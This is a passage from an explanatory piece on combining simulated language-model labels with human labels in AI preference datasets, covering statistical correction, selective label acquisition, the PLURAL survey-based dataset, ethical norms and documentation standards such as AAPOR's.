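A corrected average shows what a population prefers, but not which of the 10,000 simulated labels are wrong, and a reward model learns from individual labels. One remedy is to correct the training itself. Wei and Zhu show that the same correction works for logistic regression. The researcher fits the model to the simulated labels, then adjusts the fit by how much it changes when human labels replace simulated ones on the items that have both. The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, so the method also applies to simple reward models, though the guarantee is less clear for a neural network with billions of parameters.

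Another remedy is to buy human labels where the simulated ones are most likely to be wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a method for this called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition. A small language model first predicts how likely each person is to prefer answer A. Three larger models predict the same thing, and the method treats their average as a stand-in for the truth. If the small model gives a probability of $p$ and the larger ones average $q$, the expected squared error of the small model is

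$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

If the small model predicts 0.9 and the larger ones average 0.3, the small model's expected squared error is 0.57, treating the larger models' average as the true probability. This makes the comparison a good candidate for a human label. If all the models predict 0.9, the expected error is 0.09, and the method will probably keep the small model's prediction. The method then adjusts these scores, giving extra weight to people whom the small model predicts badly and to any group the developer has chosen to favor.

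Ding and colleagues trained one assistant entirely on the small model's guesses and another entirely on true labels, then measured how well each predicted preferences on new comparisons. With true labels for 20% of comparisons, their method closed 75% to 86% of the performance gap between these two assistants, compared with 50% to 59% for the best competing method.

But those true labels came from a language model rather than from people. The model had assigned preferences to the invented personas in a dataset called Roleplay. The result therefore shows that a small model can learn efficiently from selected labels made by another model. The 75% to 86% is also an average over personas, in collections named after Africa, Asia, North America and Europe. For the worst-served tenth of personas, the method recovered 72% to 105% of the gap, so they did not lose out. (A figure above 100% is possible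 because the assistant trained on true labels isn't a perfect predictor either.) The gap itself seems to have been small, since the method led its best competitor by only about half a point or less on a 100-point scale.

Ding and colleagues used real people's answers, from 3,130 Americans in an opinion survey, only to test which labels the method would select, and trained no assistant on them. Thirteen human raters also ranked some of the finished assistants' answers by how well they suited a persona's profile, so, as with *PERSONA*, they were judging on behalf of an invented person. On average, they ranked answers from the assistant trained with the method about as highly as answers from the one trained on all the true labels, but they put answers from the second first more often.

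With real people, the method could miss the errors that matter most. If all four models wrongly assign a probability of 0.95 to Deaf users preferring simplified English, the expected error is about 0.05, and the method will rarely send the comparison to a Deaf user. A developer also can't use the selected labels directly for prediction-powered inference. They come from comparisons on which the simulation looks weakest, so the average human-minus-simulated difference on them is poor evidence about the rest. Ding and colleagues offer a correction, but it assumes that errors follow the same pattern on selected and unselected comparisons. A developer would be safer setting aside a few hundred randomly chosen comparisons before the selection starts.

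### Starting from survey answers

A simulation can also start from human data. *PLURAL* uses the Integrated Values Survey, which covers nationally representative samples from 92 countries. It takes 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and keeps 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave. A language model reads a respondent's profile and answers, then invents a request to an AI assistant, a reply that fits the respondent's values and a reply that doesn't. For example, a respondent who said that family matters more than work might become a user deciding whether to turn down a promotion. The dataset contains about 500,000 such comparisons.

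To test whether the survey answers helped, the builders made a second dataset the same way, but from the invented characters in Persona Hub. They trained a model on each dataset and compared each model's answers with India's scores on GLOBE, an older study of national cultures. Training on the invented characters reduced the error by 7.0%, and training on the real survey answers reduced it by 18.1%. This is decent evidence that real answers improve a simulation, but it covers only one country. Another language model scored the answers, and the GLOBE scores come from middle managers, who may not think like most Indians.

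In a separate test, people in India, Brazil and Japan compared answers from *PLURAL*-trained models with answers from a model without that training, and chose which were more typical of values commonly held in their country. They chose the *PLURAL*-trained model about 66% of the time, though the result for Brazil alone could have been due to chance. Because they were judging what was typical of their country rather than what they preferred, even this test doesn't show which assistant they would rather use.

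Training also removed much of the difference between countries. The models trained for the five test countries kept only about 18% of the variation between those countries' real profiles. A different training method kept 30%, so the data evidently contained more variation than the first method kept.

Every *PLURAL* respondent answered real questions, but none of them saw the two replies whose ranking the dataset predicts for them. A respondent who values family might still find the preferred reply preachy. A developer could find out how often this happens by asking people from the same countries to rank the replies in 500 randomly chosen comparisons. Those rankings could then be used to correct the simulated ones, which are already based on human answers.

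### Which norms a mixed design satisfies

Combining human and simulated raters can overcome the objection that simulated panels don't resemble populations. If the human sample is random and large enough for each group of interest, the figure corrected with human labels is a legitimate preference estimate with a valid margin of error. The objection applies again if the developer uses the same panel on a new kind of question without new human labels.

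The design also does fairly well at limiting harm to human raters. When the answers are disturbing, 500 people each read one comparison, whereas an all-human dataset of the same size would require 10,500 readings. However, members of small groups have to read more than their share of the comparisons.

Consent becomes simpler for the human raters, who can agree or refuse, but remains difficult for anyone whose earlier answers went into the simulation, such as the survey respondents behind *PLURAL*.

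Whether a mixed design gives anyone a say depends on who chooses the questions and who may object to the result. Two developers could have identical data from South Africa, including responses from the same 500 adults. The first writes all the comparisons itself and uses the estimate of 56% as it likes. The second lets a panel of users decide which behaviors to ask about, shows them the results, and promises to reopen any decision that enough of them oppose. Their statistics are the same, but only the second developer has to answer to the people it claims to represent.

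People might want a say in who is asked for labels, because whoever makes that choice decides whose preferences the dataset will get right. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, one setting doubled the priority of a chosen tenth of the personas. Used alone, it gave that tenth more than a third of all the human labels and made the data less accurate on average across the whole group. There may be good reasons to use such a setting, for instance if an assistant is meant mainly for blind users.

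### What the documentation should state

Survey and market researchers have begun to write rules for reporting synthetic responses. Most developers of preference datasets aren't bound by these rules, but the rules are the best available model. AAPOR adopted the strictest version in June 2026, when it revised its code. It told its members that the growing use of AI was one reason for the revision, and that it would no longer wait for a fixed five-year cycle to update the code (AAPOR, 2026).

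The ICC/ESOMAR code (2025), shared by the International Chamber of Commerce and a worldwide association of market researchers, is less specific but covers more countries. In *Code in Action*, Courtright interprets a third code, from the US-based Insights Association, for researchers who use synthetic participants.

| | AAPOR | ICC/ESOMAR | Courtright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | Whoever receives the results | Clients always; the public if AI "played a significant role" | Research buyers and stakeholders |
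| Mixed samples | Say that "not all participants were human" | No separate rule | Say whether findings rest on people, simulations or both |
| Number of human responses | Required | Not specified | Not specified |
| Checking by people | State how and at which steps | State the extent of human oversight | No claim of equivalence without validation |
| Reuse of people's data | Pass on the conditions people agreed to when sharing identifiable data | Must fit the original purpose; honor objections | Consent should cover modeling and simulation |

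The number of human responses is the most useful item for judging a mixed dataset, because "validated with human raters" could mean 20 people or 20,000. AAPOR also requires researchers to describe how they generated the AI responses and, on request, to give the number of people behind any subgroup figure. ICC/ESOMAR's rule about significance is easier to evade, because a company may decide for itself that 10,000 simulated labels played an insignificant role. However, ICC/ESOMAR requires researchers to be open about gaps in how well their data cover the target group, even if they used no AI.

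None of these rules was written for training data, and a preference dataset needs a few things that they leave out. For the South African example, adequate documentation might read:

> We used this dataset to estimate what South African adults prefer. Those adults did not decide how any assistant should behave. A language model labeled 10,500 comparisons while playing personas based on census data. We drew 500 of these comparisons at random and gave each to a different adult, chosen at random from a national address list. The model agreed with the adult on 90% of them, but chose the cautious answer 6 percentage points more often than the adults did. After correcting for this, we estimate that adults prefer the cautious answer in 56% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 3 points. Only ten of the 500 adults were Muslim, so we give no estimate for Muslims. Our staff wrote all the comparisons.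 Participants agreed to commercial use of their labels and can withdraw them until we train on them.

Readers can tell from the first two sentences which claim the developer is making. Without the random draw, the correction has no guarantee. The sentence about staff makes it clear that nobody outside the company chose the questions. A real document would add the model's name and version, the full prompt and the dates, since the 90% agreement may not hold for the next version.

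The file itself should also include some of this information. If each row records whether a person or a model gave the label, and whether the developer chose the item at random, later users can separate the 500 human labels from the rest and repeat the correction.
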